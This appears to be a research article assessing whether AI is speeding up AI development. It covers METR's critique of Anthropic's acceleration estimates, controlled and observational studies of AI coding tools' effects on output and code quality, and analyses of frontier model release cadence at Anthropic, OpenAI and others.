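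METR reached its own view largely from outside evidence. Its tests of Opus 4.6 had shown clear limits, and after months of public use no one had credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. METR also had access to some unpublished Anthropic material, which it found reassuring but insufficient. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but didn't, and it redacted nothing.

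One of METR's objections is that the February report considered whether AI could fully automate research but overlooked how much AI could speed research up before then. If agents did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only set the direction, research would not be fully automated, but progress could still become dramatically faster.

Anthropic's later reports treat speed separately. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the company's internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of ...". By this wording, AI has to double the pace, and the doubling has to last. Gains from a bigger cluster of chips, or from ideas people had without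 AI, wouldn't count.

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet by a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had also lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true one exceeded 2. METR calculated from the data in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

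A public statement of "less than 2" is accurate if the estimate is 1.97, but few readers would guess that the estimate was so close to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report understated the acceleration.

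Estimates of the speed-up rose through the autumn. The Opus 5.5 system card put it at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae reports a figure of 1.7 from the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, and METR's figure in November was 1.9. METR says its figure is higher than Haiku's because it included newer, unreleased models, so part of the rise from September to November may reflect which models each estimate included. Ajeya Cotra of METR took her colleagues' investigation to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

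METR's central figures don't quite support her on their own. METR thinks the pace has roughly doubled, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Doubling is a 100% increase, so if AI contributed 80 of those 100 percentage points, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8, just short of 2.

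A different baseline could put the factor above 2. METR compared the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had chatbots and, towards the end, coding agents. The factor would be higher if the comparison were with a world without any AI, as it is in the August report. If the earlier tools had made research even 15% faster, 1.8 would become 2.07. METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so the evidence is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic is above or below 2.

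Anthropic's incentives also differ between its publications. A high uplift helps sell Claude Code, but reporting one in a safety report obliges the company to make a fuller case that its models are safe. These incentives are a reason to give METR's estimate more weight than the staff polls or the system cards, although METR depended on Anthropic for its data. The September finding may also be out of date, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to its *Announcements* page. ETV Bharat reports that the analysis McCandlish promised will cover where the company stands against its safety policy.

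### How a fourfold gain can fit inside a twofold one

A researcher who reports a fourfold gain and a company that measures less than a twofold one may both be right, partly because their baselines differ. The March poll asked people to compare their speed with what it would be without AI. Someone who was already twice as fast with the tools of 2025, and is four times as fast now, has only doubled her speed since then. Her gain would be fourfold in the poll but twofold in METR's comparison with the recent past.

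Individual output also improves a model only if the rest of the company can make use of it. If researchers each prepare four times as many experiments, they need four times as much computing power to run them. Without it, they have to delay some experiments, shrink others, and drop the least promising. The extra experiments they do run tend to be less useful than the ones they would have chosen anyway.

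Economists often describe this sort of trade-off with a simple rule. With computing power held fixed,

overall speed-up = (gain in researchers' output)^w

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much progress depends on researchers' work as opposed to computing power. At w = 1, only researchers matter, and the company speeds up as much as they do. At w = 0.5, people have to produce four times as much to double the pace. Amdahl's law sets a hard ceiling, whereas this rule lets extra work keep helping, by less and less each time.

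| Gain in researchers' output | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4× | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 12× | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

A fourfold gain is compatible with METR's 1.9 if w is about 0.46, a moderate value. A twelvefold gain would require a w of about 0.26, which would mean that researchers' work hardly matters compared with chips. It seems more likely that the Slack polls measured something looser than useful output. The rule is a rough guide at best, since Anthropic has published no value for w and the right one probably differs between tasks such as designing a new training method and fixing a data loader.

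Overestimation narrows the gap further. Suppose the true median in March was 2.5 rather than 4. The company would then speed up by a factor of about 1.6 with w = 0.5, and 1.9 with w = 0.7. Several combinations of unintentional overestimation and scarce computing power therefore lead to roughly the same overall pace, and we can't tell from the published figures which one is correct.

The sceptics' estimates have also been too low. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Survey respondents may exaggerate the speed-up, but they recognised that it was substantial earlier than some of the people who distrusted the surveys.

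Better surveys would help a little. In its review of the February report, METR asked for larger samples, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also recommended that Anthropic report how its algorithmic efficiency (how much computing power it needs to reach a given level of performance) changes over time and how much it spends on different research inputs. Those figures would be more useful than another survey because they don't rely on people imagining how they would work without AI.

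## What do studies of other software teams find about speed and defects?

Researchers have studied AI coding tools at other companies and in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. These studies have comparison groups, which the frontier developers' own figures lack. Some researchers randomly choose which tasks people may do with AI, and others compare programmers who adopt a tool with similar programmers who haven't.

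The results may not carry over to Anthropic or OpenAI. Studies take months to run and write up, so most of them cover models that the frontier developers have since replaced. The work also differs, since someone who maintains a web app doesn't have to wait for a training run. Outside users also tend to have less practice with the tools and use them less. At one company with no limit on AI spending, discussed below, programmers used an average of $856 worth of Claude Code each in April 2026. By October, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day. Outside studies therefore probably understate how much AI speeds up coding at frontier developers. Their findings about what happens to code after it is written may transfer better, since delays at that stage come mostly from human reviewers and users.

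### Time per task

The best-known trial is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, writing longer code or splitting one job into three couldn't inflate AI's measured benefit.

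Across 246 tasks, people took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to take 24% less time, and afterwards they still believed they had taken 20% less. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast when the true figure was about 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of roughly 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by the same factor in March 2026, their estimated fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. The error may not stay constant as the tools change, but these results show how far off sincere estimates can be.

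The slowdown finding is now out of date. The estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, and fewer than half of the participants had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues cautioned that later models might speed up the same people on the same projects.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI (an uplift of 1.22), and the 47 newcomers needed 4% less (an uplift of 1.04). Both confidence intervals include no gain. When METR published the results in February 2026, it called them unreliable and thought the true gain was probably larger.

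The trial had trouble because people had come to like the tools. Some programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, so the data left out these tenfold speedups. Another participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

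A randomised trial measures uplift well only if people accept being randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The heaviest AI users are the least likely to accept this, and they also most resemble the staff of a frontier developer. Most of the newer evidence therefore comes from following people who chose when to start using AI.

### Pull requests under a mandate to double them

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company with several hundred engineers told them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, so the researchers treat their results as closer to an upper bound than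 to an industry average.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company in the meantime. To isolate the effect of AI, the study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If a programmer who starts using AI goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while colleagues whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.25, not 1.5.

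He and colleagues' main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet, put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods probably underestimate the effect because they attribute much of the steep growth in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI, when AI use was also growing steeply across the company.

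Engineers knew what management was counting, but they don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to raise the count. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell. Longer hours could explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output also changed little at the date of the mandate. Each person's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept growing, to about 1.5 times its pre-AI level after three months and twice its pre-AI level after nine.

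AI raised output by 44% in repositories (separately stored codebases) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This difference helps reconcile the study with METR's first trial, which used mature projects. Age may not be the cause, because newer repositories also use more modern technology. Either way, Anthropic was founded in 2021, so much of its code probably resembles the newer group.

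The company's volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company made up the difference with AI. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because total volume had tripled, the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Human reviews also became more cursory. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and most of the typical reviewer's extra work was approving pull requests without comment.

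AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than others of similar size by the same author. Some of the time saved in writing code was therefore spent waiting for approval. Anthropic has run into the same bottleneck and adopted the same remedy.

### Releases and downloads

A merged pull request may still be far from reaching users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow the gain past the merge in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. They match each person who adopts an AI tool with someone who was equally active in the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people whose AI use is hidden.

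The study separates three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on their own. It measures output at successive stages. A commit is a saved, labelled batch of changes, and one pull request may contain several commits. A release is a version published for others to use. The table shows the increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

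| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the programmer | Agents on their own | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3× |

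Commits rise by 180% with all three generations of tools, but releases rise by only 30%. Wordy AI code may account for some of the large increase in lines of code, but it can't explain why releases grow so much less than commits. The average number of lines per commit didn't fall, which suggests that people aren't just making smaller commits.

People tend to adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, which would exaggerate all these effects. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub's paid plan had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23% increase. Even if that whole 23% comes from busy periods, most of the agents' 109% effect on commits remains.

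The release figures are less certain because most programmers released nothing in the weeks before adoption, and the study had to exclude them from this estimate. Claude Code raised its users' releases by 29%, but the effects of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own agent, used alongside the programmer, were close to zero. Releases also take time to prepare, so some of the extra code may have reached users after the 30 weeks ended.

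The averages also depend heavily on people who were previously less active. Agents working alongside programmers raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of the sample, but by 62% in the most active quarter. Professional engineers at a frontier developer are presumably more like the most active quarter, though they have better models.

Access to better models may raise output more than practice does. Demirer and colleagues found that among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the tool's effect on commits declined and then levelled off under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. If practice were the main cause, the effect would probably have climbed more steadily. In He and colleagues' data, output grows with each person's accumulated use of AI, but they can't separate this from the effect of new models, because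 the models were improving over the same period. If better models are the main cause, frontier developers benefit first, since they can use a new model before releasing it.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Its key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which expresses how easily one ingredient can replace the other. At zero the two are like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. They estimate 0.25, which is close to that extreme. They also give the earlier stage's output a weight of 0.75 and human effort a weight of 0.25. If human effort stays fixed, the standard formula for this kind of model becomes

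gain at the next stage = (0.75/g³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where g is the gain at the previous stage. Autocomplete made programmers change 3.28 times as many lines. Putting g = 3.28 into the formula gives 1.54 times as many files, close to the measured 1.51. Repeating the calculation four more times gives 1.09 times as many releases, against a measured 1.10.

Even if the growth in code, g, were unlimited, the formula predicts that the next stage would grow by at most 59% and that releases, after all the stages, would grow by about 9%. A tool that only writes code therefore reaches the limit of its benefit quickly, much as in Amdahl's law. Agents do better than the formula predicts because they also help with later stages, for instance by preparing whole pull requests. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and they chose its two values to fit the autocomplete results, so the close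 fit isn't independent confirmation. The agents' results are more informative because they suggest that the limit rises as AI takes over more stages.

The remaining gain seems to disappear after release. About 100,000 new iPhone apps came out in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025's surge, and the number of new Chrome extensions roughly doubled. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't rise in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the additional apps may be poor. Or people may have no more time to discover and try apps than before, in which case even good ones would go unnoticed. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

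App store figures also leave out software that organisations build for themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. These are self-reports, and nobody has checked whether the tools work well. Internal software matters here because it makes up much of what a frontier developer's engineers write. A better tool for monitoring training runs, for example, would have ready users within the company, but they would not appear in download counts.

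The smallest estimate comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science* of 160,097 programmers on GitHub. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) in the United States, and that this has raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. The 3.6% average includes people who use AI little or not at all, so it isn't directly comparable with estimates for people who have adopted an agent. Still, the study suggests that AI can write a large share of the code without adding much to the amount people contribute, so a company's announcement that AI writes most of its code may not mean that its output has risen much.

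### Defects and maintainability

Faster coding helps less if the code breaks more often or is harder to change later. At the company with the mandate, the share of pull requests that engineers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written pull request, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix within two weeks than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage, because these metrics miss many defects and don't measure how easy the code is to maintain.

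A stable failure rate also means more failures when output grows. Reverts per programmer rose 1.4-fold as pull requests per programmer rose 1.8-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, faster than new features. The company's records don't show whether its engineers are clearing old problems, as Anthropic's did with the API errors, or repairing new ones.

The clearest warning comes from a study of open-source projects, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026). It looked at projects before and after their first pull request from a coding agent, and compared them with similar projects that hadn't adopted one. It also split the adopters by whether they already showed signs of using an AI code editor such as Cursor.

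| Change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editor (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

Static-analysis warnings come from a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, and the complexity score estimates how hard the code is for a person to follow. Projects new to AI sped up considerably, especially in the first month. Projects that already used an AI editor gained almost no speed on average, and by the sixth month they were adding fewer lines than expected. Complexity rose in both groups. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted Cursor, also found a short-lived gain in speed and a lasting increase in complexity.

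The second group is small, and its increase in warnings isn't statistically significant. Its complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the difference. Its projects were also more popular and busier, which may have limited how quickly they could absorb changes. Despite these limitations, this group is in some ways the better comparison for frontier developers, because both used AI tools before agents arrived.

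*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 151 participants, almost all of them professionals. Programmers first added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without, and those who used AI finished in 30.7% less time at the median. To test whether AI had made the code harder to understand, the researchers then randomly gave the finished code to new programmers, who had to extend it without AI. The second group needed about as long to extend AI-assisted code as other code, and the quality of their work was similar.

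The two results don't necessarily conflict. Borg and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2024, when people mostly used AI through autocomplete and chat and saw the code as it went in. Each participant also added only one feature. The open-source projects accumulated changes for months, many of them written by agents working alone, and complexity can build up even if each change looks acceptable. The studies also measure different things. The experiment's main result is the time people took, while the open-source result is a complexity score, and a higher score doesn't prove that the next programmer will take longer. Researchers could learn more than either study shows by having agents work on a codebase for six months and then timing people as they extend it. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the tool used to score code quality in the experiment, but the time measurements don't depend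 on that tool.

In *Our new report* (2025), CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, found 10.83 issues per pull request in 320 pull requests with signs of AI authorship and 6.45 in 150 without them, a ratio of 1.7. Logic and correctness errors were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability problems were more than three times as common. CodeRabbit acknowledges that some of the pull requests it classed as human may have involved AI, which would make the true difference larger.

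Other problems could instead inflate CodeRabbit's ratio of 1.7. CodeRabbit counts issues per pull request, not per line, and longer changes have more room for mistakes. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written pull request had 66 lines, 1.6 times the median of 41 for the others. If CodeRabbit's sample had a similar imbalance, size alone would account for nearly all of the 1.7. CodeRabbit also has a commercial reason to find that AI code needs more review. *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a post on Stack Overflow's blog, repeats the same numbers, but it adds no independent support because CodeRabbit wrote and sponsored it. The original report faults AI for leaving out error checks, but the post says AI adds them almost twice as often as people do.

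The outside evidence is stronger for growing complexity than for a higher rate of immediate failure. This matters for a company that ships quickly, because complexity may do little harm for months and then slow every later change. Complexity could also matter less than it used to if agents, rather than people, do most of the later work on the code, but none of these studies tests that.

### From eight times the lines to more releases

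In Demirer and colleagues' data, agents working alongside programmers raised the number of lines changed by 741% (to about 8.4 times as many), close to Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. The increase on GitHub came with 2.1 times as many commits, 1.65 times as many pull requests and 1.2 times as many releases. Anthropic's figure should contain less waste because it counts only merged lines. But it still counts lines, and on GitHub most of the apparent gain in lines did not carry through to commits.

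Lines of code were a better guide at the company with the mandate, where lines per programmer rose about 2.2 times at April 2026 levels of AI use while pull requests rose 1.8 times. The programmers there were professionals whose employer expected to use the code in its products, whereas GitHub also contains many experiments and abandoned projects. Anthropic's engineers are more like the programmers at that company, so more of their eightfold gain may be useful than the GitHub figures suggest. It is unclear how much more, because neither study includes a group of professionals who merged eight times as much code.

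The later losses have different causes and won't all affect a frontier developer equally. Human review limits Anthropic much as it limits other companies, and having software do the review removes the queue but means fewer people read the code. Finding users is much less of a problem for a company that can send an update to everyone who already has Claude or ChatGPT, so product updates should keep more of the gain than a new app does. New models also have to go through training and safety testing, so the 20% to 30% gain in open-source releases can't simply be used as a forecast for them.

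## Are frontier models being released more often?

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick (2026), who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, proposed a test of whether AI is helping to build AI. If it is, even in a very limited way, the developers that benefit should ship models, products and harnesses faster over time. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI, and not at the developers that had seemed to be catching up in 2025.

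Outsiders can check how often models are released because release dates are public, whereas most of the evidence on how much AI coding tools help is held inside the companies. But release frequency can overstate or understate the tools' effect, because it also depends on how a developer divides its progress into releases. The other developers aren't a clean comparison group either, since Google also generates most of its new code with AI and anyone can buy Claude Code.

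### Two counts of flagships

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), an online analysis published the day after Mollick's post, covers five developers from early 2023 to June 2026. It counts distinct, publicly available flagship models and major new versions. It excludes point releases and minor checkpoints so that a developer can't appear to release models faster by issuing more version numbers.

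| Developer | Releases since early 2023 | Releases in the latest four quarters | SwiftAlerts' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | Accelerating, rate roughly tripled |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | Accelerating, rate more than doubled |
| Google | 8 | 4 | Flat until a burst in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | Declining |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | Steady |

SwiftAlerts concluded that two developers were accelerating and three weren't, as Mollick had said. It added that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often could also explain the acceleration.

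However, the totals don't follow the rule. Fable 5 was the only Anthropic model in those four quarters with a whole new number, so Anthropic's total of six must include point releases. Based on the release dates in a table published by Epoch AI, the six are probably Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and Fable 5, and OpenAI's five are probably GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5. Counting point releases is defensible, but then the rule no longer protects against version inflation.

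The count of zero releases for Meta is also wrong, since Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Meta still wasn't releasing flagships quickly, because its previous one, Llama 4, was a year old by then. Google is a closer call than the verdict suggests, because its latest annual rate was only one release below OpenAI's.

Three months later, Mark Sullivan (2026) compared the two halves of 2026 in *Fast Company*. Anthropic went from releasing a flagship every 46 days in the first half to every 26 days in the second half, up to 22 September, while OpenAI slowed from every 46 days to every 51. Sullivan also found that the time between wholly new flagships had hardly changed at either company. In his view, many of the releases repackaged an earlier flagship at a different price. For example, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna brought the advances of GPT-6 Astra to faster and cheaper models.

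Sullivan doesn't state his counting rule, but the release dates hint at it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol in the 152 days after GPT-5.5, or one every 51 days. He therefore seems to have counted Sol as a flagship, although he describes it as a cheaper relative of one. Anthropic's 26 days would fit four releases in the 105 days after Fable 5, but only three of its releases in that time were Opus or Fable models. The fourth may be Sonnet 5, a mid-size model, or Mythos 5.1, which came out on the same day as Fable 5.1. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.1.

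Leaving out the doubtful entries raises Anthropic's second-half figure from 26 days to 35. Counting only OpenAI's main models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in the first half, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in the second) gives an average gap of 66.5 days in both halves, which agrees with Sullivan's remark about wholly new flagships.

### How long a model stays on top

Epoch AI counts a model only if its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at release is higher than that of every earlier model from any developer, whether or not its own developer calls it a flagship. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026. Their median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, o1's, lasted 98 days.

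The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this as a sign of fiercer competition, with new leaders arriving sooner but improving less on the previous one. Much of that competition was between OpenAI's own models. By the scores in Epoch's table, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro held the lead one after another.

Leads didn't get much shorter after the drop from GPT-4's year in first place. GPT-5 lost first place in October 2025, and the next five leaders lasted 42, 23, 56, 28 and 49 days, a median of six weeks. GPT-5.5 Pro followed and had led for 54 days by the date of the newest model in the data. If this measure shows any acceleration since 2024, it is a shortening of the typical lead from seven weeks to a little over six.

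The count is also fragile because Epoch treats any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. In June 2026, Epoch announced that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, 161 to 160, ProPakistani reported. By early July, when Epoch published its count of leaders, it had recalculated the index, and the recalculation alone put GPT-5.5 Pro back ahead by 0.3 points. The uncertainty interval on each score spans more than ten points, so the data never showed which model was better.

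Time spent in the lead is a poor way to apply Mollick's test, because leads get shorter when more developers compete near the frontier, even if none of them releases models faster than before.

### Anthropic's two lines

Anthropic's release dates show how a developer can speed up by one measure and hold steady by another. Opus was its top line until June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5, a more capable and more expensive model, while continuing Opus. Epoch's table gives release dates for the models up to Fable 5. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives them for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) gives the date for Fable 5.1, and its announcements page gives the date for Fable 5.2.

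| Model | Release date | Days since the last Opus or Fable | Days since the last model in the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 73 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 42 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 | – |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 45 | 57 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 39 | 84 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21 | 60 |
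| Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 48 | 69 |

The gaps between Opus releases have shortened only slightly, from an average of 62 days before Fable 5 to 58.5 after it (60 overall). The Fable line is slower, averaging 76.5 days, though two gaps are very few to judge by. Anthropic seems to have almost doubled its speed only in the combined column, where the first three gaps average 62 days and the last five average 33.

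A model every 60 days from one line and every 76.5 days from another comes to about one every 34 days, almost exactly Anthropic's combined pace from June. Customers got new models more often, but someone who used only Opus waited as long as before for the next one.

Whether Opus still counts as a flagship is debatable now that Anthropic has a stronger line, Fable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls Opus "once-flagship" and describes Opus 5 as a workhorse for everyday use, but also reports that it beat Fable 5 at many tasks. If a flagship is the model a developer presents as its most capable, the sequence continues from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and excludes the later Opus models. The average gap between flagship releases since November 2025 is then 58 days. The first three gaps average 62 days and the last three average 55, but this small decrease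 depends on the 12-day gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, when Anthropic was opening its new line.

### OpenAI from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's main models form a single sequence. Their release dates up to GPT-5.5 come from Epoch's table. The general release date of GPT-5.6 comes from Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), and that of GPT-6 Astra comes from 新智元. The date for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from TecAdmin (2026), a roundup that took its dates from the vendors' pages.

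| Model | Release date | Days since the last main model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The average gap between releases is 67 days. The first four gaps average 65 days and the last three 69, so the sequence shows no acceleration over these 15 months. The sequence leaves out GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. Including it lowers the average gap to 58 days but shortens the gaps in the first half of the sequence, so the later releases look slower.

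OpenAI has also added product lines. Since September 2026 it has sold Astra for the hardest work and Sol for everyday use. GPT-6 Sol came out 19 days after Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol came out on the same day as GPT-6.2 Astra. Counting each of these models as a flagship makes OpenAI's releases look like they are accelerating because it has more product lines, as with Anthropic.

### Where counts go wrong

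Version numbers are as much a marketing decision as a technical one. Techzine calls naming conventions subjective and says that GPT-5.6 was not a leap like GPT-4 or o1, but that the step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 deserved a new number. Every count of OpenAI's flagships includes GPT-5.1, though it scored 149.8 on the ECI, against 150.0 for GPT-5. Some earlier updates got no new number. Epoch's table lists versions from November 2024, January 2025 and March 2025 that OpenAI all sold as GPT-4o. Counting by name leaves out those three updates but includes GPT-5.1, which makes 2026 look faster than 2024 even if OpenAI was updating its main model equally often.

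Segreto argues in *The Release Clock* that the time between flagships last halved partly because developers began shipping smaller steps in between instead of saving everything for an annual flagship. A company can make that switch only once, so the trend it creates won't continue by itself.

A company can also move a name to a different tier of model. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model OpenAI sold, but by September "Sol" referred to the cheaper everyday version. Someone tracking the Sol line would be comparing two different tiers.

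Small variants add to the number of releases without much extra development. In 2026, Sonnet 4.6 came out 12 days after Opus 4.6, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4 came out 12 days after the full model. Google released Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon within 36 days in October and November, or one every 12 days if every model is counted. But before Argon, Google had gone 236 days without replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro as its top model. Google would therefore have appeared to be slowing down in September and speeding up sharply by mid-November.

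The highest release rates come from counting several developers together. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 came just one week after Anthropic's latest model, but that gap doesn't measure how quickly either company releases models. 新智元 counted 14 flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI and at least 28 from ten Chinese developers in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every six days or so. Those 42 releases came from 12 companies, so each company released a flagship about every 76 days on average. The article also quotes a prediction by Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, that new models would arrive daily by early 2027. For these 12 companies to release one model a day between them, each would have to release a flagship every 12 days.

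The same article describes a chart, widely shared on X, that combines releases from only OpenAI and Anthropic and shows the gap between major models shrinking from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026. Combining the companies can't explain that fourfold drop, because the chart covers the same two throughout. New model lines, smaller variants and the switch to numbered updates could account for a large part of it.

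Cumulative charts look like acceleration to a casual reader because the line can only rise. A steady pace gives a straight line, and the line bends upward only when releases are coming faster. SwiftAlerts explains this and adds a second chart of the number of releases in the previous four quarters. With five or six releases a year, though, including or excluding one disputed model changes that number by about a fifth. The chart also begins in 2023, when Anthropic had only just started selling models and could easily triple its yearly releases from a low base.

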